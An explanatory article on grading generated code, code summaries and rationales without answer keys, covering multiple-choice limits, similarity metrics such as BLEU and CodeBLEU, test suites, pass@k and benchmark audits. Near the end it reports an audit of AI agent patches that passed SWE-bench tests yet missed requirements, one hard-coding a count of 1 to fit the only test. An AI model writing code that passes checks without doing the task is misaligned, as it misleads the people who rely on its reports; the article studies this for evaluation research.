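# Grading generated code, code summaries and rationales without an answer key

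## Why an answer key settles a multiple-choice question but not a program, a summary or an explanation

Language models write programs, translate them between programming languages, summarise code in prose and explain their own answers. Measuring how well a model does these tasks means grading its output, usually thousands of outputs at a time. Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade because each question has an answer key, a stored correct answer that a computer can compare with the response. Programs, translations and summaries have no such key, and neither do rationales, the written reasoning or explanations that a model gives with an answer, a program or a verdict. The grade has to come from somewhere else, such as tests, a proof, or the opinion of a person or another model.

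A short Python function receives a position `i` in a list of `n` items, counting from 0, and returns the position before it.

```python
def prev(i, n):
    return (i - 1) % n
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division. For `i = 3` and `n = 5` the function returns 2. For `i = 0` it returns 4, because in Python `-1 % 5` is 4, so the first item's predecessor is the last item.

### How a key grades an answer

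A multiple-choice question about this function might ask what `prev(0, 5)` returns in Python and offer four options: A, -1; B, 0; C, 4; D, 5. The key is C, so the grader reads one letter from the response and checks whether it is C. It needs no knowledge of Python and reaches the same verdict every time. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, describe the format as "cheap, needs no judge, and grades exactly".

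The chance level is also known. A blind guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, and blind guesses on N independent questions are all right with probability 1/k^N. For five questions with four options each, that is about one in a thousand.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* why multiple-choice questions are convenient to grade. Every question has a set of correct outputs, and grading a response means deciding whether it belongs to that set. For most questions, the set is too large to list because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. Multiple choice reduces the set to one by offering a correct answer among several wrong ones and accepting only that answer.

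Turning a question into multiple choice changes the task, because the model has to pick out a correct answer instead of producing one. Chandak and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and free-response form. Agreement between the two sets of marks was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice mark was higher.

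### What the key misses

Guessing is the simplest way for a multiple-choice score to overstate what a model knows. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest can expect a score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. Since the chance level is known, a tester can correct for this by computing (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. But the correction assumes blind guesses. Anyone who knows that positions in a five-item list run from 0 to 4 can rule out -1 and 5 in the question above and then has an even chance of answering correctly, without knowing how Python treats negative numbers.

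Eltahir and colleagues measured how much models gain from this kind of elimination. They took several questions about the same passage, put all the options into one list, and asked the model to assign each question its answer. A model that recognises its answers should score no lower than it does under ordinary multiple choice. On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension over long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 0.955 to 0.923, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.704 to 0.467. When the researchers filled the longer list with implausible options instead, every text model scored at least as well as it had under ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

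Models can also do well without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly college-level subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge). All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 0.557 on ARC, where random guessing gives 0.25. The paper prints exact scores for six of the models, ranging from 0.433 to 0.535 on ARC and from 0.388 to 0.492 on MMLU. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark when the models saw only the options, and in 25 (or 27, by another count in the same paper) when they also saw the question.

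Whether answering from the options alone is cheating depends on how the models do it. The researchers read 180 of the written reasoning traces on ARC and found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, discarded false options, or inferred the question and then answered it. Among traces that guessed at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of those that ended in the right option and 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high score on options alone doesn't prove that a test is worthless, but it does mean that the score reflects something other than answering the question as written.

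Removing such questions from a test has proved hard. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 0.204 on the remaining 8,128, below the chance level of 0.25, but GPT-5.6 scored 0.515. The options are complete legal statements, and a well-informed reader can often tell which one sounds like real law. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options are pointers such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, and Ovcharov found no sign that they gave away the answer.

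Answer keys are sometimes wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers relabelled part of MMLU by hand and found a non-negligible share of errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at about 6.7%, concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. Other samples look cleaner. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts had marked 9 of 373 MMLU questions as flawed. One way to find bad keys is to look for questions that nearly every model gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two errors found this way in a high-school statistics examination with 25 multiple-choice questions. Many of the faulty mathematics keys in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treat constant-rate growth or depreciation as linear. A question can also have two right options when the key accepts only one. In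 *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found this fault in MMLU-Pro, which was made harder than MMLU by having a language model write extra wrong options.

Comparing a model's letter with the answer key doesn't show how the model chose it. Models sometimes give correct answers with faulty reasoning, and one that picked option C because it looked plausible gets the same mark as one that traced `prev(0, 5)` correctly.

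These are all serious faults, but testers can address them without changing the grading method. They can subtract the guessing rate, or hide the question to see whether the answer choices alone give away the answer. If a key is wrong, they can change one letter and regrade every model in seconds.

### What "correct" means for free-form output

A program is correct only if it meets its requirement on every valid input, so a single failure makes it incorrect. For `prev`, a valid input is a list length `n` of at least 1 and a position `i` from 0 to `n - 1`.

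For a translation the source program supplies the requirement. The translation is correct when it has functional equivalence with its source, meaning that the two programs give the same output for every valid input. The obvious translation of `prev` into C keeps the expression exactly as it was:

```c
int prev(int i, int n) {
    return (i - 1) % n;
}
```

| i | n | Python | C |
|---|---|---|---|
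| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | -1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the bug. In Python, the result of `%` takes the sign of the second operand, according to *Binary arithmetic operations* in the Python documentation. Dickinson (2017), in a message on Python's bug tracker, derived the behaviour of C's `%` from two rules in the 1999 C standard. Division drops the fractional part, and the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder must equal the original number. So in C, -1 / 5 is 0 and the remainder is -1. The C program compiles, runs and raises no error, which is why *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) lists this operator among the differences between languages that cause silent failures.

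A summary of code has to be factually consistent, meaning that everything it says about the code is true, and it has to tell the reader enough in words the reader can follow. "Returns the previous index, wrapping to the end" is a good summary of the Python function but false of the C function. "Subtracts one and takes a remainder" is true of both but nearly useless. These qualities come in degrees. When Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had nine people grade summaries for *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the raters gave each summary three scores from 1 to 5, for content adequacy, for conciseness, and for fluency and understandability, rather than marking it right or wrong.

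A rationale can be graded on soundness and on faithfulness. It is sound if each step is true and follows from what came before, and faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose a model writes, "When `i` is 0, `i - 1` is -1. The remainder of -1 on division by `n` is `n - 1`, so the function returns the last index." This rationale is sound for the Python function but not for the C function, where the second sentence is false even though the line of code is identical. If the model recognised `(i - 1) % n` as a common idiom, answered from memory and composed the explanation afterwards, the rationale would be sound for the Python function but not faithful. An accurate report of muddled reasoning would be faithful but unsound.

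### Why no stored answer covers these cases

Many different outputs are correct. A C programmer could correctly translate the line without a remainder operation, by returning `n - 1` when `i` is 0 and `i - 1` otherwise. There are endlessly many other correct versions, including ones that use a loop or a lookup table, or only rename the variables. One stored program is only a reference, an example of a correct output, and other correct outputs may look nothing like it. For summaries, the reference itself may be bad. Crupi and colleagues note that reference summaries usually come from developers' comments in software repositories, which can be of low quality.

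For ordinary questions, Chandak and colleagues propose having the model answer without seeing any options, then having a second model check whether the answer means the same as the stored one. This works well when all correct answers mean the same thing and differ only in wording. More than half of the benchmark questions they examined did not meet that condition without their options, and they say the method does not suit translation, summarization, theorem proving or coding.

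Requirements also leave cases open. "Return the previous index" does not specify whether the function should wrap round at the first item or report that nothing comes before it. It also does not cover an empty list, where `n` is 0, Python raises an error and the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. Two programs that differ in such a case may both be acceptable, and a grader that rejects one of them has added a requirement that nobody wrote down. Programming languages have had similar gaps. Before 1999, as Dickinson notes, the C standard left the sign of a remainder with a negative operand to each compiler, so whether the C version of `prev` was a correct translation depended on the compiler.

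The hardest problem is that a correct program must work for every valid input, and there are usually too many to try. Python's integers have no upper limit, so `prev` has infinitely many valid inputs. In C with 32-bit integers, there are about 2.3 × 10^18 valid pairs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 73 years. Prose descriptions of code have the same problem, since "wrapping to the end" is also a claim about every list length.

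No tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Suppose one existed. For any program P and input x, we could write a function that runs P on x, discards the result, and then returns `(i - 1) % n`. This function is equivalent to `prev` if P eventually stops on x, but not if P runs forever, because then the function never returns. By comparing the function with `prev`, the tool would therefore determine whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist. Such problems are called undecidable.

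Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a result that covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, there is "no effective general method for deciding" which is which. Rice worked with sets of numbers that a program can generate, but the result also applies to properties such as "returns the right answer on every input". Rice showed that the same result holds for functions that always return a value, so endless loops are not the cause.

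The theorem rules out a grader that takes any program and any requirement, always gives a verdict, and is never wrong. Individual programs can still be proved right or wrong, and Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, we can prove that the C function that returns `n - 1` when `i` is 0 and `i - 1` otherwise matches the Python function. When `i` is 0, Python computes the remainder of -1, which is `n - 1`. When `i` is larger, `i - 1` is already between 0 and `n - 2`, so taking the remainder doesn't change it. The two functions therefore agree on every valid input, and this short argument covers infinitely many list lengths (in C, as many as its integers can hold). The same reasoning shows that the C version with `%` fails exactly when `i` is 0 and `n` is at least 2. A tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "unknown".

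### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can pass a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. The C version of `prev` that uses `%` is wrong, but a grader that tests it only with `i = 3` and `n = 5` would pass it, because it and the original both return 2. A grader that instead compares each translation's text with the original line `(i - 1) % n` would fail the correct version, which tests for 0, and pass the broken one, whose line is identical to the original.

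Benchmarks in use sometimes pass wrong code and sometimes fail correct code. Crupi and colleagues found that for 9 of the 230 Java problems in CoderEval, a code-generation benchmark, a function with an empty body passed all the tests. Rabbi and colleagues found correct C translations marked as failures because the grading script omitted a compiler option that links the mathematics library. A wrong multiple-choice key causes both errors on the same question, since everyone who picks the right option fails and everyone who picks the option listed in the key passes.

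The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a grader checks 80 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, and it rejects 8 of the correct ones and accepts 5 of the wrong ones, its false-rejection rate is 10% and its false-acceptance rate is 25%. Neither rate is very useful alone, because a grader that accepts every program has a false-rejection rate of 0% but a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

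Neither rate also measures how far a user can trust a pass. The grader in this example accepts 77 programs, of which 5, about 6%, are wrong. If the grader judged a weaker model's output, with 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, at the same two rates it would accept 18 correct programs and 20 wrong ones. More than half of the programs it accepted would then be wrong.

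## Scoring by textual similarity to a reference

A tester with no answer key may still have a reference, and the easiest way to use it is to measure how much text a new output shares with it. The best-known measure is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced for translation between human languages. They wanted a faster alternative to human evaluation, which could take months, so that developers could check the effect of each day's changes. Researchers later applied BLEU to generated code and code summaries.

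### How BLEU computes a score

BLEU splits the output (the candidate) and the reference into tokens, which are words in prose and names, numbers, operators and brackets in code. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Each n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without that limit, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a one-word precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". The limit lowers this to 2/7.

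BLEU normally computes precision for n-grams of each length from one to four tokens, then combines the four values with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision drops steeply as n grows, and the geometric mean keeps single-token matches from dominating the score.

Precision alone would reward very short outputs, since a candidate consisting only of "of the" can match perfectly. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

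```text
BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

The score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report it in points. Good work can score far below the maximum. In the original experiments, a human translator scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four.

### A wrong program that outscores a correct one

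Suppose the stored reference for the C translation of `prev` is `((i - 1) % n + n) % n`, which has 13 tokens. Adding `n` turns the remainder of -1 into a valid position. The two candidates are the faulty translation, `(i - 1) % n`, and the correct one that tests for 0, written here as `i == 0 ? n - 1 : i - 1`.

| | `(i - 1) % n` (wrong) | `i == 0 ? n - 1 : i - 1` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7 | 11 |
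| 1-grams matched | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 |
| 2-grams matched | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| 3-grams matched | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| 4-grams matched | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0 |

The wrong candidate is a piece of the reference, so all its n-grams match and it is penalized only for being short, which gives it a score of e^(1 − 13/7), or about 0.42. The correct candidate scores zero because it shares no 4-gram with the reference, and the score is a product that includes 4-gram precision.

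Papineni and colleagues expected zeros to be very rare because they added up the matches over a whole test set before computing the precisions. To score one output at a time, researchers often use smoothing, which adjusts the counts to avoid zeros. If we add 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the first, the correct candidate's score rises to about 0.18 and the wrong one's stays at 0.42. Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct program would also accept the wrong one.

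The candidate that scored 0 is a better program than the reference because it works for every valid input. In the reference, the sum inside the brackets can exceed the largest 32-bit integer when a list has more than 2^30 items (about 1.07 billion), and C leaves the result undefined.

BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable, because BLEU has several variants. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) traces the differences between them to how they smooth, whether they score each sentence or the whole test set, and bugs in the software.

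### What other similarity metrics change

ROUGE is a family of metrics that emphasise recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. In the example, the wrong candidate gets 7/13, or 0.54, and the correct one gets 3/13, or 0.23. METEOR combines precision and recall over single words and lowers the score when adjacent words in the reference are separated in the candidate. It also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word, so "running" can match "run". ChrF compares sequences of one to six characters.

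BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. The metric pairs each candidate token with the most similar reference token and averages the similarities to get a precision, P. Pairing each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averaging gives a recall, R, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

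CodeBLEU adds information about program structure. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted average of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a single-token precision in which keywords such as `int` and `return` count five times as much as other tokens;
- the share of the reference's syntax tree, its nested structure of statements and expressions, that also occurs in the candidate, with names removed;
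- the share of its data flow, the record of which variables each value comes from, that also occurs in the candidate.

In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, a function that should return `y` returns `x`. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs. In another pair of examples, CodeBLEU separates a wrong candidate from a correct one more clearly than BLEU does. The candidate with a wrong type and a missing bracket scores 75 on BLEU and 70 on CodeBLEU, while a correct candidate with one variable renamed scores 76 and 88 (the paper also prints 68 and 84 for it). The syntax-tree and data-flow comparisons both miss some serious errors. Changing `i - 1` to `i + 1` alters neither the data flow nor the tree without its leaves, so only the text-matching parts of CodeBLEU can detect it.

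Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU correlated better than BLEU with programmers' ratings on three tasks. In translation from Java to C#, for example, the correlation was 0.970 for CodeBLEU and 0.940 for BLEU. But each correlation is based on the average scores of only three or four systems, which is too few to establish such a small advantage.

*CrystalBLEU* (2022) excludes from the score n-grams that most programs in a language share, such as `) ;` in C. The CrystalBLEU software counts n-grams of one to four tokens in a body of code and ignores the most frequent ones (500 in its usage example), so a candidate gets no credit merely for being written in the same language as the reference. This doesn't help with the wrong version of `prev`, because that candidate's remaining n-grams still match the reference.

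All these metrics treat resemblance to the reference as a sign of correctness. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* that this applies to embedding scores as much as to n-gram counts.

### What a small gain means for summaries

By 2021, researchers were routinely using small gains on these metrics to claim that one code summariser was better than another. *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) tested whether people would notice the difference. In the study, 226 annotators rated summaries of 383 Java methods, each with a reference summary and summaries from five models. The annotators marked each summary for conciseness, fluency and content adequacy, and also gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100, which the researchers compared with the metrics.

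Five models form only ten pairs, too few to show what a gain of one or two points means. The researchers therefore made 100 artificial systems by replacing some of a model's summaries with others that the annotators had marked higher or lower. For each pair of systems, they checked whether a statistically significant difference in metric score corresponded to one in the human marks.

On every metric, gains of less than 2 points did not reliably mean better summaries. For gains between 2 and 5 points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but BLEU computed over the whole test set did not. BLEU also had the highest rate of false alarms (a significant gain in score with no matching gain in human marks), whatever the size of the gain.

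The human marks are a weak standard, though. Crupi and colleagues examined the data four years later and found that people who had rated the same summary often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.2 for content adequacy. With clearer guidelines and nine raters, Crupi and colleagues reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on their own set of summaries.

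Random disagreement partly averages out over hundreds of summaries, so Roy and colleagues' comparison of whole systems may still be valid. But noisy marks can hide a real difference between systems, and a metric that correctly detects it is then counted as wrong. The models were also old, the newest dating from 2020, and some of their summaries contained placeholders for unknown words. The 2-point threshold is a good reason to distrust small gains, but it may not apply exactly to today's models.

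*Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) measured how well similarity metrics correlate with human ratings of code summaries. BLEU's correlation was about 0.45 for accuracy and 0.48 for completeness, while one embedding measure reached 0.55 for completeness. None of the metrics tested predicted conciseness ratings well.

### How the metrics compare with programmers' grades for code

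Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to generated code in *Out of the BLEU*. Five models generated short Python answers to 472 programming questions from CoNaLa, a dataset built from Stack Overflow. Sixteen programmers graded the answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), and each answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The study added artificial systems to the five models, for a total of 81 systems.

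The table gives the share of system pairs for which the metric and the programmers disagreed about whether one system was better or about which one was better. The first four rows cover pairs whose metric scores differed significantly.

| Gap in metric score | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
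| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No significant gap | 85.5% | 80.9% | 72.0% | 64.7% |

The low figures in the first row are misleading. Roughly half to two thirds of the pairs less than 2 points apart had no significant gap and belong in the last row, where the programmers usually found a difference.

Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend requiring a gap of at least 5 points before claiming with 95% confidence that one model is better on this dataset. Their figures support that rule for chrF and ROUGE-L, but BLEU was wrong for 12% of pairs with gaps of 5 to 10 points.

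BLEU can miss a large difference in quality between unaltered models. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, scored 33.0 on BLEU, and the best version of an older model called TranX scored 33.1. On the programmers' grades, rescaled to 100, Codex scored 60 and TranX 40. Codex also led by 10 points on ChrF.

The second dataset required Python classes for cards in the game Hearthstone. The evaluation used 66 test cards, two models and four graders. The paper sets the threshold at 2 points, and again its figures support this only for some metrics. ROUGE-L and chrF agreed with the graders on every pair with a larger gap, but BLEU disagreed with them on about a quarter of such pairs. These results are weaker than those for CoNaLa because all 29 systems came from only two original models.

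Average BLEU scores can also hide large differences in usefulness. Asked to join a list of three strings in a CoNaLa task, one model wrote code that built a set from the wrong strings, but scored 48 out of 100. As Evtikhiev and colleagues observe, a system that always produced such answers would have about the same average as one that gave perfect answers half the time and scored 0 on the rest. The second system would be much more useful.

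Similarity scores can also rise while less of the code works. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) made 90,000 translations between six programming languages, varying the number of example translations in the prompt from 0 to 625. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of translations that compiled peaked at 61.8% with 25 examples and then fell, while BLEU and CodeBLEU kept rising slightly up to 625 examples.

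### What researchers still use

Researchers still use these metrics despite these findings. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviewed 29 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which researchers prompted language models to summarise code or code changes. Of these, 22 reported text-overlap scores, always including BLEU. Only three used embedding-based or similar learned scores, always alongside overlap scores.

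Fourteen of the 29 studies also had people or language models judge the summaries. By the review's count, overlap scores agreed strongly with those judgements in about 43% of cases and weakly or inconsistently in 57%. The 43% figure overstates the agreement, because some of the studies it includes found only that scores and ratings rose together.

An output that improves on the reference can get a lower overlap score, because the improvements make it less similar to the reference. This problem gets worse as models get better. In one study in the review, human evaluators compared developers' descriptions of code changes with ones written by language models, and judged a model's description the best in 78% of cases.

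### Where these metrics remain defensible

Text-overlap metrics take almost no compute, and the same software gives the same score every time. They also work on fragments and on code that does not compile. Running the code is a more direct check, but it needs tests, which someone has to write for each new task and language.

Evtikhiev and colleagues add that tests can fail to separate two weak models that pass almost nothing, even though one may be much closer to a solution. In their example, the task is to remove empty values from a Python dictionary. One attempt filters the dictionary but has a stray closing bracket, while another just lists the values. Both fail every test, yet a programmer could repair the first in seconds. A similarity score can give partial credit for such attempts, but it can also give credit to useless code, as with the 48 points for the wrong set.

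Textual similarity scores are best supported for comparing whole systems on the same test set, with the same references and software, when the difference in scores is large and statistically significant. The studies above favour chrF or ROUGE-L for code and METEOR or chrF for summaries. Similarity scores are also reasonable for daily checks during development, because a sudden drop is a reason to look at the outputs. They were never intended for grading single outputs, and Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU's scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgement.

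When a task has essentially one correct output, checking for an exact match works better than measuring overlap. Ren and colleagues tested three systems that repaired small bugs in Java functions. All three scored above 90 on BLEU, although programmers rated them between 1.4 and about 2 out of 5. A repair changes only a few tokens, so a function that still contains the bug matches nearly all of the reference. The share of exact matches ranged from 3% to 18% and correlated almost perfectly with the programmers' ratings, though there were only three systems to compare.

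Similarity to a reference is also useful for detecting copying. Evtikhiev and colleagues left Codex out of the Hearthstone comparison because it reproduced the reference programs, apparently from its training data. Those copies would have received the maximum score on a similarity metric.

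## Running generated code against a test suite

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one, so two correct programs can both pass even if they share no text. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, graded OpenAI's Codex this way on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems they wrote by hand. They also computed BLEU scores for the same answers and found that the scores of correct and wrong programs overlapped.

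### From a response to a verdict

Grading one response takes five steps.

1. **Extract the code.** A model may surround its program with explanation or keep writing after the function ends. Chen and colleagues cut Codex off when it began a new line with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`.
2. **Build it.** The grader installs any libraries the program needs and, in a language such as C, compiles it. A failed build counts as a failed program, even if the fault lies in the grading script, as with the missing compiler option that Rabbi and colleagues found.
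3. **Run it on each test input.** Generated code can damage the machine it runs on, so graders use a sandbox, an environment cut off from other files and networks. They also need a time limit, because some programs never stop.
4. **Compare the outputs.** The expected value is the test's oracle, the thing that decides what the right behaviour is. Most comparisons require exact equality, but numerical work needs a tolerance for rounding.
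5. **Record a pass or a fail.** Normally a program passes only if it passes every test. Some benchmarks also report the share of tests passed.

### The pass@k score

A model can give a different answer each time it sees the same problem. The usual score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. A tester could make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with a pass, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that pass, and compute an estimate for each problem:

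```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one pass.

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failed attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

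A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83. It treats 0.3 as the model's true pass rate, but that is only an estimate from ten attempts. Underestimating the rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so the formula's answer is too low on average.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 attempts (pass@100). The second figure applies to a user who can pick out a working program, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests. It is also more sensitive to bad tests. If a model never solves a problem but 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests, pass@1 for that problem is 0.05 and pass@100 is above 0.99.

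### Tests that miss a bug

Here are two small test suites for the C translation of `prev`. Suite A checks that `prev(1, 5)` is 0, `prev(3, 5)` is 2 and `prev(4, 5)` is 3. Suite B adds a fourth test, that `prev(0, 5)` is 4.

| Expression returned | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| `i == 0 ? n - 1 : i - 1` (correct) | pass | pass |
| `(i - 1) % n` (wrong) | pass | fail |
| `i == 0 ? 4 : i - 1` (wrong) | pass | pass |

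Suite A accepts the faulty translation because none of its tests use the first position. A coverage tool, which records the lines the tests run, would still report 100%, since every test runs the function's only line. Suite B catches that bug but accepts a program that returns 4 for the first position in a list of any length. A test with a second list length, such as `prev(0, 3)`, would catch this second bug.

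Tests in published benchmarks can be much weaker than these. Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval, which has 230 Java and 230 Python problems, before using it in their own study. Besides the 9 Java problems whose tests accepted an empty function, they found 17 whose tests accepted a function containing only a line such as `return 0;` or `return null;`. The tests for one Python problem accepted `return None`. The reference solutions for 20 Java and 39 Python problems failed their own tests. Removing all of these problems left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. These checks find only the worst suites, since a suite that rejects `return 0;` may still accept a program with an ordinary bug.

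*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, the first large attempt to strengthen a benchmark's tests. One HumanEval task is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's answer sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. It passed every HumanEval test because the small sets in those tests happened to come out sorted. EvalPlus exposed the bug by passing the list `[6, 8, 1]` as both arguments.

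EvalPlus asks ChatGPT for difficult inputs, then makes thousands more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the reference solution and the generated program on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to write the expected outputs. This method is called differential testing. In the `prev` example, subtracting 1 from the position in the input (1, 5) gives (0, 5), which catches the faulty translation.

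The same change applied to (0, 5) gives the position -1, which isn't valid. EvalPlus filters out such inputs with contracts, which are conditions that every input must satisfy. For `prev` the contract would be `0 <= i < n`.

Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval from fewer than 10 tests per problem to an average of 764. Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered pass@k by at most 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the expanded set. The researchers also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, which can produce wrong expected outputs when a method takes them from those solutions.

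Most of the new tests were redundant, and a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem was nearly as effective. EvalPlus chose them based on which branches of the code each test ran, which wrong programs from other models it caught, and which mutants it caught. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`. Mutants can reveal gaps in a test suite that coverage misses. For example, Suite A covers all of `(i - 1) % n`, but the correct translation still passes Suite A after `n - 1` is changed to `n`.

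### Wrong patches that pass in large projects

HumanEval's problems are single functions, while SWE-bench uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how SWE-bench is graded. An agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run commands, receives the text of a report or request and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests come from the developers' own fix, and the agent never sees them. The patch must pass the tests that failed on the old code, and it must still pass the ones that already worked, which checks that it has not broken anything else.

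SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that developers screened by hand. A successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks that span four programming languages and need larger changes.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) audited patches that had passed these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all of the patches, with two attempts at each task. The audit system refuted 61 of 805 patches on Verified (7.6%) and 219 of 751 on Pro (29.2%).

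TestJack uses an agent based on GPT-5.5, which splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It looks in the patch for branches that no test runs, for hard-coded answers and for ordinary mistakes, and writes a new test for each suspected fault. TestJack refutes the patch only if at least one new test meets four conditions:

- it checks something that the task description requires;
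- the reference patch, written by the project's developers, passes it;
- the audited patch fails it;
- a second agent, which judges from the description and not from the reference, agrees that the requirement is real.

One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record each album's image files, and the description required a new database column for them. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch didn't create the column. It passed because the only assertion that changed in the official tests checked whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. The patch failed Navidrome's existing database tests, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

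Another patch, for the Open Library website, had to move readers' notes between book records and count the notes that could not move because of a conflict. The patch always returned 1 as the count, which was correct for the official test because that test contained exactly one conflict.

### How far to trust a refutation

Anyone can rerun TestJack's tests and see that the reference passes and the patch fails, which is better evidence than a model's opinion alone. But a rerun proves only that the two patches behave differently. Language models judge whether that difference is an error, which depends on what the description requires.

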